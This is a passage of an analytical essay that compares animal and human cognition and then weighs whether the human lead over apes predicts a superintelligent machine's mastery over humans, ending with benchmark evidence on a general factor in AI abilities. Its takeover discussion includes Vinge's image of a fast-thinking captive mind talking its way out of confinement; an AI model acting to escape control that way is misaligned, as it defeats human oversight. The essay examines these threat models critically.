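Even if the record stands, chimpanzees probably don't have better working memory than people in general. Read and colleagues estimate that a chimpanzee can hold and use about two items at once, give or take one, compared with about seven for an adult human. They doubt that Ayumu was using working memory at all, because Matsuzawa compared the ability to a camera. Other researchers rate chimpanzees higher. *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, an article in The Conversation, describes an experiment in which chimpanzees searched closed boxes for food and had to avoid the ones they had already emptied. The best of them remembered at least four items, and one remembered more than seven. Read and colleagues object that the researchers compared their best chimpanzees with the average child. When the boxes changed places and the chimpanzees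 could tell them apart only by appearance, just one of the nine reached the level the researchers used for that comparison.

### Pigeons and the three doors

In the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of an American game show, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host opens another door, always one without the prize, and lets the contestant switch to the last door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong two times in three, and whenever it is wrong the prize is behind the last door. Most people stay, because they think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize.

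*Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?* (Herbranson and Schroeder, 2010) turned the puzzle into a task without words. A pigeon pecked one of three white keys. All three went dark for a second, then the pecked key and one other lit up green, and the pigeon got grain if its second peck was on the correct key. Six pigeons did up to 100 trials a day for 30 days. Six students did 200 trials of the same task, choosing squares on a touch screen to earn points. Another six pigeons and six students did a reversed version, in which staying with the first choice won two times in three.

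| Trials on which the player switched | At the start | At the end | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons, switching pays | 36% | 96% | 100% |
| Students, switching pays | 57% | 66% | 100% |
| Pigeons, staying pays | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| Students, staying pays | 30% | 28% | 0% |

The students' final switching rate in the ordinary version is close to what psychologists call probability matching. A player who matches probabilities switches on two-thirds of trials because switching wins two-thirds of the time. This strategy wins only 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of the time, or about 56%, while always switching wins 67%. The pigeons could do better without understanding the puzzle. They learned to repeat whichever response was rewarded more often, as the reversed version confirms.

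The pigeons also had more than 2,500 trials, while the students had 200. Herbranson and Schroeder point out that the students had almost stopped improving after the first 50, but don't rule out that the students would have kept learning slowly. The students' 66% average is also very imprecise because there were only six of them, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 86%.

A second laboratory got a different result. Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012), in *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*, found that students began switching on most trials much sooner than pigeons did. Some pigeons and some students came close to switching every time, but most did not. When Mazur and Kahlbaugh raised the chance of winning by switching to 90%, every student and all but one pigeon learned to switch on almost every trial. They concluded that a large part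 of the difficulty, for both pigeons and people, is noticing which choice wins more often.

It is therefore doubtful that pigeons are better at this task, but people clearly do worse than they could. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, suggest that people keep looking for a strategy that wins every time, even when none exists. This habit is useful in a world full of patterns, but it lowers their scores here. Schooling may strengthen such habits. Herbranson and Schroeder cite a study in which nearly all university students believed that staying and switching were equally good, and the only participants who saw that switching was better were a few eighth graders, the youngest group.

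Birds' habits can also lead them to choose badly. According to *Irrational choice and the value of information*, starlings chose irrationally in one experiment because information, which helps a bird decide what to do next in the wild, was useless in the experiment. Unlike birds, people can have the puzzle explained to them, and Herbranson and Schroeder had to exclude a thirteenth student who already knew it.

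### A guessing game between rivals

Martin and colleagues had six chimpanzees, in three pairs of mother and offspring, play against each other in a game of pure competition. Both players pressed left or right on a touch screen. One, the Matcher, won pieces of apple if the choices were the same, and the other, the Mismatcher, won if they differed. Sixteen Japanese students and twelve men from Bossou, a village in Guinea, played one version of the game among themselves, never against the chimpanzees.

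Game theory predicts how often players should choose each side if both guess accurately what the other will do. Suppose the Matcher earns four pieces of apple for a match on the left and only one for a match on the right, while the Mismatcher earns the same on either side. If the Mismatcher chose the sides equally often, the Matcher could always go left and earn an average of two pieces a round. The Mismatcher can prevent this by going right 80% of the time. Going left then earns the Matcher 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 pieces a round, and going right earns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the Matcher gains nothing by favouring either side. For the same reason, the Matcher should choose each side half the time. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Oddly, a change in the Matcher's rewards should alter only the Mismatcher's behaviour.

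The chimpanzees behaved almost exactly as the theory predicted. In three versions of the game, it predicted that Mismatchers would go right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, and they went right 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. In the version that people also played, the chimpanzees' choices differed from the predicted frequencies by about 2 percentage points on average, and the humans' by about 13.

This difference remained when Martin and colleagues counted only the chimpanzees' first 400 trials, as many as the human groups had played. Low stakes don't explain it, because the men in Bossou played for large sums by local standards and did no better than the students, who played for little. People in other experiments miss the equilibrium by similar amounts. But the chimpanzees had used touch screens in earlier research, and six animals from one institute are a small sample. The explanation is also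 less certain than the result. Martin and colleagues found that the chimpanzees responded more strongly to their opponents' recent choices, but they left a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions out of that analysis because the animals had pressed almost entirely on one side.

Playing close to the equilibrium also does not mean that these chimpanzees would have beaten these people. Against a predictable opponent, a player earns more by leaving the equilibrium and exploiting the pattern. People who understand the game can also work out the 80% figure and use a random-number generator to make their choices. Still, of the famous wins, this is the most likely to reflect better cognition. Keeping track of a rival matters a great deal in chimpanzee society. Martin and colleagues think human ancestors may have lost some of this skill as their brains specialised in language, which the players in this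 experiment were not allowed to use.

### Sixteen tasks for children and apes

Comparing abilities overall takes more than a few striking tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward or comparing quantities. Six concerned other minds, such as following someone's gaze or learning by watching. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests, over several days.

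| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Following a reward when its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Choosing the larger amount after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Locating a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
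| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The chimpanzees were reliably better than the children at three tasks, the children were better at nine, and there was no reliable difference on the other four. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, because that should give them a similar lead on every task. They think humans are born with special skills for learning from others and gain most of their other advantages through culture. But they acknowledge that the human speciality may be reasoning about causes they can't see, including other people's thoughts, since the children also did better at the physical tasks that required them to judge a hidden cause.

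The chimpanzees did outscore the toddlers on three tasks, but the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Their largest win, on the stick task, comes from a single attempt per participant. An adult human would have no trouble with any of these tasks, so the battery provides no exception to the superiority of adult humans. It is more useful for showing where humans lead before schooling begins, and that lead varies widely from task to task.

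Critics think the social half of the profile is unfair to apes. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected that the apes had to learn from an unfamiliar human. They said apes do learn by watching a familiar ape or a person they have bonded with. In a review described by NPR (2017), Leavens, Bard and Hopkins add that researchers test apes through cage bars and that most of these apes, unlike the children, have had little early practice with human customs such as giving and taking.

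Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no significant difference between apes dealing with a human and apes dealing with another ape. In their own study, the apes were bolder than the children. In *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, a response to earlier criticism from Boesch, Tomasello and Call add that captive apes do not seem to have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and that apes raised by humans may have more. These replies make it unlikely that the human testers caused the whole gap, but a score of 10% for copying probably understates what chimpanzees can learn from a friend.

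### Whether skills come in bundles

Bräuer and colleagues conclude from findings like these that there is "not one cognition". Each species has the skills its way of life required, and these skills evolved independently. Dogs are outstanding at communicating with people but unremarkable at physical problems, where wolves sometimes beat them. They even cooperate poorly with other dogs. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools from leaves and sticks, but do not seem especially good at learning from each other or cooperating. On this view, whether dogs or crows are more intelligent is a bad question, and researchers ask it only because they use humans as the standard.

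The standard can make animals look less capable than they are. Chimpanzees did badly at judging what others can see when they had to beg humans for food, but did well when they had to compete with another chimpanzee for it. Small differences between tests can also reverse a result. Bräuer and colleagues cite a finding that orangutans are better than chimpanzees at holding back an impulse, and attribute this to fiercer competition for food among chimpanzees. But chimpanzees held back more readily than orangutans in the study by Herrmann and colleagues, so it is unclear whether there is a consistent difference for the species' ways of life to explain.

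Other researchers have reported a general factor in animals, both among individuals of the same species and in comparisons between species, but the first does not imply the second. Suppose two dogs score 40 and 50 on physical tasks and 60 and 70 on social ones, while two chimpanzees score 60 and 70 on physical tasks and 30 and 40 on social ones. In each species, the animal that does better on one set of tasks also does better on the other, so each species has a general factor. Yet the dogs score lower than the chimpanzees on physical tasks and higher on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues report that real dogs and chimpanzees differ in the same directions. A general factor among dogs is therefore compatible with what Bräuer and colleagues believe about dogs and chimpanzees.

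An average score across tasks also doesn't show that there is a general factor. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, for example, combines the results of 13 tasks from the battery into one score for each of 99 chimpanzees. This score is a convenient summary, but researchers could calculate it even if the 13 abilities were unrelated. The three-species comparison does provide weak evidence of limited clustering. In all three species, individuals with better self-control did better on the physical tasks, but not on the social ones.

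A general factor across species would be more relevant to comparisons between unequal minds. If it depended on brain size, apes should easily beat monkeys, whose brains are much smaller. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the 16 tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either these species are alike in the abilities that the battery measures, or the battery is too crude to tell them apart.

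Bräuer and colleagues make a strong case against assuming that skills go together in other species as they do in humans. They don't deny that skills can cluster, and we can't judge from a list of specialists how strong the clustering is on average. There can be many exceptions even when a general factor exists, as we saw with the model of human test scores.

### Macphail's challenge

The psychologist Euan Macphail went much further, proposing in 1987 that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence at all. In his view, a fish may fail where a monkey succeeds because it can't see the stimulus well, can't make the required response or doesn't want the reward. The difference should disappear once researchers allow for these factors. He made an exception for humans, who have language.

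The proposal has more support than one might expect. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, describes a series of tests on pigeons. In each, the birds showed either the ability being tested or a bias similar to a human one. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* compared pigeons with monkeys on a number task and a spelling task first used with primates. It examined the details of their performance as well as their success rates, because two species can get the same score by different methods.

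Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute because a defender can always blame an animal's failure on the wrong reward or apparatus. Zentall treats it mainly as a challenge to find the conditions under which an animal shows what it can do. The best evidence against it may come from birds that store food. According to Bräuer and colleagues, Clark's nutcrackers and marsh tits can remember more than 100 hiding places for several months, which neither eyesight nor appetite obviously explains.

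Macphail and Bräuer's group both reject the idea that intelligence rises step by step from one species to the next, up to humans. Macphail thought that all other animals were equally intelligent, while Bräuer and colleagues think that different species are ahead on different tasks. If either is right, humans are the only species with a large general lead over other animals.

### The exceptions that remain

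Bräuer and colleagues list further cases in which animals match or outperform people, many of which don't involve better thinking. Chimpanzees waited longer for extra food than human adults did, but people are much more patient when the reward is money, so the two species may differ in what they want. Chimpanzees also accept any offer above zero when another player divides a reward, while people often turn down an unfair share and get nothing. Refusing looks irrational in a single round, but it may benefit people in a society that punishes unfairness. Trained pigeons classified medical images as cancerous or harmless about as well as experienced pathologists. Birds of prey have superb vision, and dogs and elephants have a superb sense of smell.

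Rats had a more convincing advantage over people than the animals in the three-doors problem did. In an experiment that Bräuer and colleagues describe, rats and people learned to sort visual patterns into categories. They did equally well with new examples when a simple rule separated the categories, but the rats did better when the answer depended on combining several features. People kept looking for a rule, a habit that hurt their performance, as habit had with the three doors.

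By a strict count, therefore, animals beat adult humans in about three cases that plausibly reflect how the animals think: the memory of food-storing birds, the chimpanzees' play in the guessing game and the rats' sorting. Only the birds' advantage is dramatic, and it is over ordinary human memory, not over people who had trained for months at the same task. The count would be higher if cognition included perception, as it does for Bräuer and colleagues.

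The count also depends on which tasks researchers choose. They can only compare species on tasks that an animal is able to attempt, which excludes algebra, contract law and nearly everything else that adults do with language. Published comparisons therefore make the gap look smaller than it would across the full range of human activities. On the other hand, humans design the tests, and they may never have thought of the tasks at which a bat or an octopus would outperform them. The evidence supports the conclusion that adult humans are better than any other animal at virtually every mental task that matters to humans. Other animals are better at some mental tasks, but these are narrow skills that give them no advantage elsewhere.

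## Reasoning from the gap between animals and humans to the next gap

Humans outperform other animals at virtually every mental task that matters to humans, and many writers treat this lead as a precedent for what machines could do to us. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom compared Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned about 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. He said Witten's brain is larger and may have some useful differences in wiring, but is otherwise basically the same as Kanzi's. Only about 250,000 generations separate us from our last common ancestor with Kanzi, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so Bostrom inferred that the differences must be fairly minor. Yet these differences took our ancestors from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. He concluded that another significant change in the machinery of thought could have enormous consequences,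 and he expects machines to bring one.

As an argument with premises, it goes like this:

1. Modest changes in the brain turned apes into humans.
2. Those changes gave humans mastery over apes.
3. Machines can exceed human brains by more than human brains exceed those of apes.
4. Therefore, machines will surpass us at least as completely as we surpass apes, and could gain the same mastery over us.

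The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises unless a second improvement would matter as much as the first. Heating water from 95 to 105 degrees Celsius turns it into steam, but another ten degrees only makes the steam hotter. If the change from ape to human crossed a threshold like this, a larger change above the threshold could have a smaller effect.

### Einstein and the village idiot

People often support the third premise with a picture from Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*. Yudkowsky draws a long line of intelligence on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end. The two humans almost touch, though in everyday life they seem to be at opposite ends of the scale. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein has at most some minor "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. Bostrom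 used the same picture in his talk, and Haas (2015) quotes the passage in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*. Bostrom predicted that AI would need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's and more again to reach the village idiot's, but would pass the physicist Edward Witten moments later.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Neither could settle this by measuring, because the line has no unit. Einstein and the village idiot are close together if distance means difference in brain design, but very far apart if it means contributions to physics, since the village idiot, like the chimpanzee, has made none.

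Even with a unit of measurement, which gap is larger can depend on whether we compare ratios or differences. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is the larger ratio, a factor of five against three, but the step from chimpanzee to human is the larger difference, 5 points against 2. The post also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That 450 cc range is not much smaller than the 550 cc gap between the smallest of those brains and the largest chimpanzee brains. Brain volume is a crude measure of ability, but these figures do not support the idea that all humans occupy a single point on the scale.

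If the human range were narrow, we might expect machines to cross it quickly. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). But computers took only three years to get from an untrained person's level to a trained person's at sorting photographs into categories, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). A lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, describes a trend towards faster crossings. Computers took until 2015 to reach human level on a test released in 1998, and much less time on newer tests. These times also depend on how much money and computing power people devoted to each problem, so they are poor evidence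 about how wide the human range is.

Slate Star Codex suggests that the range of human intelligence may be wide. On an imaginary scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine improving at a steady rate would then spend most of its climb from mouse to Einstein among humans. The blog also finds a wide range alarming, because if evolution could add so much intelligence so quickly, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as builders can make a hydrogen bomb bigger by adding hydrogen. A wide human range would therefore count against a sudden leap from village idiot to Einstein, but not against a large gap above Einstein.

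In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't show that AI could easily progress from the level of the least capable people to that of the most capable. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. An amateur building a car from scratch might conclude that once it matches the slowest of these, it will soon match the fastest. But a mechanic can repair a broken rocket car in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done, while the amateur's car has none of that design. Human brains may vary for a similar reason. Harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, which would leave a spread of ability however hard it was to design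 a better brain.

This weakens MIRI's argument, in its reply to Davis, that if one generation of random genetic recombination can produce an Einstein, engineers who plan their designs should be able to achieve much more. Einstein may have been an ordinary human design with unusually few faults, and removing faults from a design is different from improving on it. Grace's objection concerns how hard it is to improve on the human design, and doesn't show that this design is close to the best possible.

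There is some reason to think human intelligence is not close to the maximum possible. By evolutionary standards, humans built civilizations almost as soon as they were able to, so our abilities are probably close to the minimum needed to do so. It would be a strange coincidence if they were also close to the maximum. Still, room for improvement doesn't show how large the next gap would be. The machine that Chalmers discusses would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that such growth is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. In most fields, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty new drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.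 Thorstad doesn't rule out a gap as large as the one Chalmers discusses, but argues that nobody has given good enough grounds to expect it.

### The elephant and the mouse

Bostrom says that a superintelligence would be to us as a human is to a mouse, and Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger brains than mice but no mastery over them. Brains had grown in size and complexity much more before humans appeared than they did between apes and humans, without bringing comparable power. An argument based only on apes and humans relies on the one step at which such growth was followed by control of the planet.

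Chimpanzees don't rule mice either, although their encephalization quotient, which adjusts brain size for body size, is five times the mouse's. That ratio is larger than the one between humans and chimpanzees, and unlike the elephant's brain size, it can't be put down to a large body. Davis's examples show that a large gap in brains is not enough for mastery. They do not refute the second premise, which says only that the particular changes that produced humans brought mastery, but they make it matter what those changes did that earlier ones had not.

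MIRI answered that a machine's advantages would be unlike any difference between mammals. Engineers could run it faster, give it more memory, edit it, copy it and let the copies share what they remember. Evolution would have had great trouble producing most of these advantages, so their absence in nature is weak evidence about whether they are possible. MIRI therefore saw no special reason to expect the next gap to resemble the one between elephants and mice.

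This is a good reply to Davis, but if a machine's advantages are unlike those between animals, our lead over apes is also poor evidence of what machines would achieve. The ape and elephant examples then show only that some differences between minds can bring mastery and others do not. To find out which kind a machine would have, we need to look at its actual advantages. Speed is the easiest of these to quantify.

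### A million times faster

Bostrom thinks a speed-up of at least a millionfold is physically possible. In his talk he gave the speed of signals in the brain as 100 metres per second at most, while light travels about three million times as fast. He also said that a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while an ordinary transistor can switch a billion times a second, five million times as often.

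MIRI's figure of about 115 years comes from dividing a million hours of thinking by the roughly 8,766 hours in a year, which gives just over 114. The table shows how much thinking a mind could do in a given time at three speeds.

| Time that passes | 10 times human speed | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 10 hours | 42 days | 114 years |
| A day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
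| Three months | 2.5 years | 250 years | 250,000 years |

MIRI imagines a small community of AI scientists whose only advantage over human scientists is this speed. They could make advances "by Tuesday" that would have taken us tens of thousands of years. MIRI compares them to someone who travels a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and who could conceivably come to dominate that era.

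This arithmetic doesn't establish the conclusion, for two reasons. First, Bostrom's ratios compare components, and a machine may need a great many switching operations for something a brain does in a few steps, so a computer with very fast parts can still think slowly. Second, 115 years of history involve more than 115 years of one mind's thinking, because millions of people worked at once, ran experiments and built things. In one hour, a million human researchers also put in a million hours of thought. The fast mind's advantage over them is that each of its thoughts can build on the last. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one.

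Extra speed also lets a mind do only what it could already do, but sooner. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a millionfold speed-up, the dog would live those thousand years in less than nine hours and would presumably still be unable to do algebra. Vinge called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in some way other than speed. He thought the difference was profound, though hard to describe.

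The sped-up dog is a counterexample to the idea that speed can replace every other ability. It is a much weaker objection to MIRI's example of the scientists, who start with human minds and can already do science. Vinge thought that even the weak kind of superhuman mind, which is only faster than ours, would be hard to control. He imagined you locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your time, he argued, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

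Vinge also explained the human lead over animals partly in terms of speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, while we can try out possibilities in our heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. But our ancestors gained this enormous increase in speed from a new way of solving problems, not from running an animal's mind more quickly. A dog doesn't have this method, so there is nothing of the kind to speed up. If humans already have the most powerful method possible, however, a machine could add only speed and scale.

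### Whether humans are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch believes that people are "universal explainers". In his view, a mind that can invent and criticize explanations can in principle arrive at any explanation, so we could understand anything another mind could. Some minds are faster or have better memories, but he thinks we can make up for both with tools.

Computer science offers a precise parallel. A device with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can't check whether a long row of opening brackets is followed by exactly as many closing ones, because it runs out of states to count with. With unlimited memory and a few simple rules, it can become universal, able to run any program that any other computer can run. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, suggest that humans crossed a similar threshold. Once a system is universal,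 they argue, it is limited by its total resources rather than by the complexity of its individual parts. On this view, people who fear that AI will take control are assuming a second threshold, one that would put machines as far above us as we are above other animals. Barak and Edelman see no good evidence for one.

The strict result about computers does apply to us. A person with enough paper and patience could work through by hand any program that a superintelligence runs. But a million billion steps would take about 32 million years at one step per second, and the person would not have to understand any of them. Very simple systems can also be universal. Barak and Edelman point out that a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a trivial rule can be universal if it is large enough. Nobody considers such a grid our intellectual equal. Two systems can therefore both be universal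 in this sense and differ by almost any amount in practical ability.

Deutsch's claim about explanations is therefore much stronger than the result about computers, which does not prove it. Our language lets us form infinitely many sentences, but it may still be unable to express some things, just as a notation for whole numbers can represent infinitely many numbers but not one half. We can extend our notation or our language whenever we notice that something is missing, but we cannot tell whether we would always notice.

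Believers in universality sometimes ask what useful thing a machine could do that human civilization would never manage, however long it had, just as chimpanzees will never launch a rocket. It is hard to think of an example, but that is weak evidence for universality, because a chimpanzee could not have thought of the rocket.

The more practical reply is that an idea can be out of reach even if nothing rules it out in principle. We can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and for anything larger we have to use notes and combine the parts a few at a time. Suppose that understanding a system requires considering every combination of three of its thousand parts. There are about 166 million combinations, so someone who spent five seconds on each and never slept would need 26 years, and would have forgotten most of them by the end. A mind that held all thousand parts at once might see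 directly how they fit together. Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees may hold only about two items in mind, and this seemingly quantitative difference may partly explain why they can't grasp ideas that we find easy.

Mathematics recently supplied a real case. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that existing kinds of mathematics so far appear to have been enough for the proof, and likens the approach to the very deep search that won chess games for Deep Blue. Universality would lead us to expect this, since the machine took familiar kinds of steps, just far more of them.

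But the proof consists of 17 million lines of code, which computers have checked and no human has read through. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take a full-time worker about 24 years. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that it doesn't deserve to be called a proof, because a proof should give people understanding. Their objection is about the word "proof", since the theorem is true either way, but it shows that people can know a result is true without understanding why.

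The gap may not last. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports Alpöge's view that most of the proof is probably unnecessary, so mathematicians may eventually extract a version they can follow. Ideas are often much easier to learn than to discover. Barak and Edelman give the example of quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover but is now learned by undergraduates whose brains are no better than those of the ancient Greeks. If this also holds for what machines discover, we will be able to understand some of their discoveries, as no ape can understand ours, but explanations that come after a contest is over won't help us win it.

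### Alice, Bob and the source of human power

All the arguments so far compare one mind with another, which may be the wrong comparison. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines a Stone Age genius, Alice, and an average present-day American, Bob. Alice might spend the whole day fetching a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents, as well as furniture, electronics and information. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but very little of that intelligence was his own. He benefits from discoveries that earlier people shared and accumulated, and from banks, instant messages and other means of coordinating with millions of strangers.

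Barak and Edelman roughly estimate that since the Scientific Revolution, world output has grown about 10,000-fold and the distances we can measure in space about a trillion-fold, though our brains are the same as those of our hunter-gatherer ancestors. They add that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could learn from more predecessors, not because he was smarter. Since human power has grown this much without a change in our brains, the difference between our brains and those of apes cannot by itself explain how much power we have over apes today.

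Tests on young children also support this. Toddlers did no better than chimpanzees on physical tasks, but were far better at learning from others. Perhaps the decisive change was that our ancestors became able to keep what other people had found out, so each generation could start where the last one stopped. This would also answer Davis's puzzle, because the growth in brain size from mouse to ape did not bring this ability.

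The ape comparison then shows what happens when a species that accumulates knowledge meets one that barely does. Humans facing a machine would not be in the apes' position, because we already accumulate knowledge. A machine somewhat smarter than a person would be more like an exceptionally gifted colleague. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann among them. To outdo such a project alone, a machine would have to surpass a whole society, which is much harder than surpassing any one person in it.

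Individual ability still matters in two ways. First, a mind has to be good enough to take part in a culture at all. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* recounts Bostrom's observation that animals do not reach human abilities even when people train them intensively, so giving an ape access to a library would not give it human abilities. Second, some achievements depend on the best single mind available. Grace writes that if the best mathematicians can solve problems up to a difficulty of 9, then society as a whole can't solve a 10, and a machine that can is ahead of all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best human.

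A machine also wouldn't have to start from nothing, as Alice did, because AI models learn from human writing. Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker reads or hears about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, and that future models will train on about a trillion, which would take the worker half a million years. (Their essay says five million because of a division error.) Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people both at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. They could also share skills more easily, since a developer can copy a trained model as often as the hardware allows, while every new surgeon needs years of training.

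Some of the inheritance is harder to pass on. People pick up habits and customs by living among others, and a factory embodies knowledge that even its owner may not be able to write down. Bob's power also depends on his rights, his job and his bank account, which society might not grant to a machine.

Given the role of culture, humans' large lead over apes is not a good reason to expect a single machine modestly smarter than a person to have a similar lead over humanity. The extrapolation works better for a large population of machines that think fast and share everything they learn. They could build up knowledge much faster than we do, and our position would then resemble that of the apes in the respect that matters. Grace thinks AI systems are more likely to add to a stock of knowledge that humans share, because the systems' owners will sell the work they do, just as households today sell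 their labour instead of inventing a private technology. That would protect us only if people could absorb what the machines add, and 17 million lines that nobody has read are an early sign that people may not keep up.

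## How evenly AI systems outperform people

Large AI models are the first non-human minds that people have tested on thousands of human tasks, including law exams, programming and report writing. We can therefore check whether abilities rise together in a mind very different from ours, without extrapolating from apes.

### A general factor in AI scores

AI models that score higher on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, tend to score higher on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard for which one company, Artificial Analysis, had run the same tests on every model. The main sample had 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. The twelve benchmarks covered areas including academic knowledge, scientific programming, following instructions and professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with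 an average correlation of 0.79. A single factor accounted for 79% of the variance in scores, compared with the 40–60% that the general factor g typically explains in human intelligence tests.

Other studies found similar results. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also used scores from Artificial Analysis, so it is not fully independent of Zhu's study. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in creativity. It tested models in six creative domains, and one factor explained 77% of the variance even after the researchers allowed for differences in reasoning ability.

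| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |

The forum post that predicted weaker correlations in AI than in humans was therefore wrong, at least about benchmarks.

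The factor also helps predict scores on other tests. Zhu hid the scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work in turn and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A model's average on those eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and using three factors instead explained 81%. So a model that is well ahead of another on the usual tests will probably also be ahead on a new, similar test.

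### Reasons to discount the correlation

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 20 on the first test and 30 on the second, and another scores 30 and 20. Two models from 2026 score 80 and 90, and 90 and 80. Within each year, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other. Yet across all four models, the correlation between the two tests is 0.95, because the newer models do far better on both.

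To correct for this, Krakauer subtracted from each score the part that a model's release date predicts. One factor then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%. In Zhu, a similar correction reduced the factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was small enough that the true drop could be zero or twice as large. The correction may also remove too much, since newer models have real improvements that help with many tasks. A dominant factor remained in both studies after the correction.

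The comparison with human intelligence tests is misleading for another reason. A general factor explains more of the variance in a group whose members differ more in general ability. In the earlier model of human test scores, g explains 36% of the variance in a test with a loading of 0.6. If people's general ability varied three times as much and their specific strengths stayed the same, g would explain

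(0.36 × 9) / (0.36 × 9 + 0.64) = 0.84

or 84%. Leaderboards include everything from small, cheap models to the strongest in the world. A high percentage therefore doesn't show that any one model's abilities are more even than a person's.

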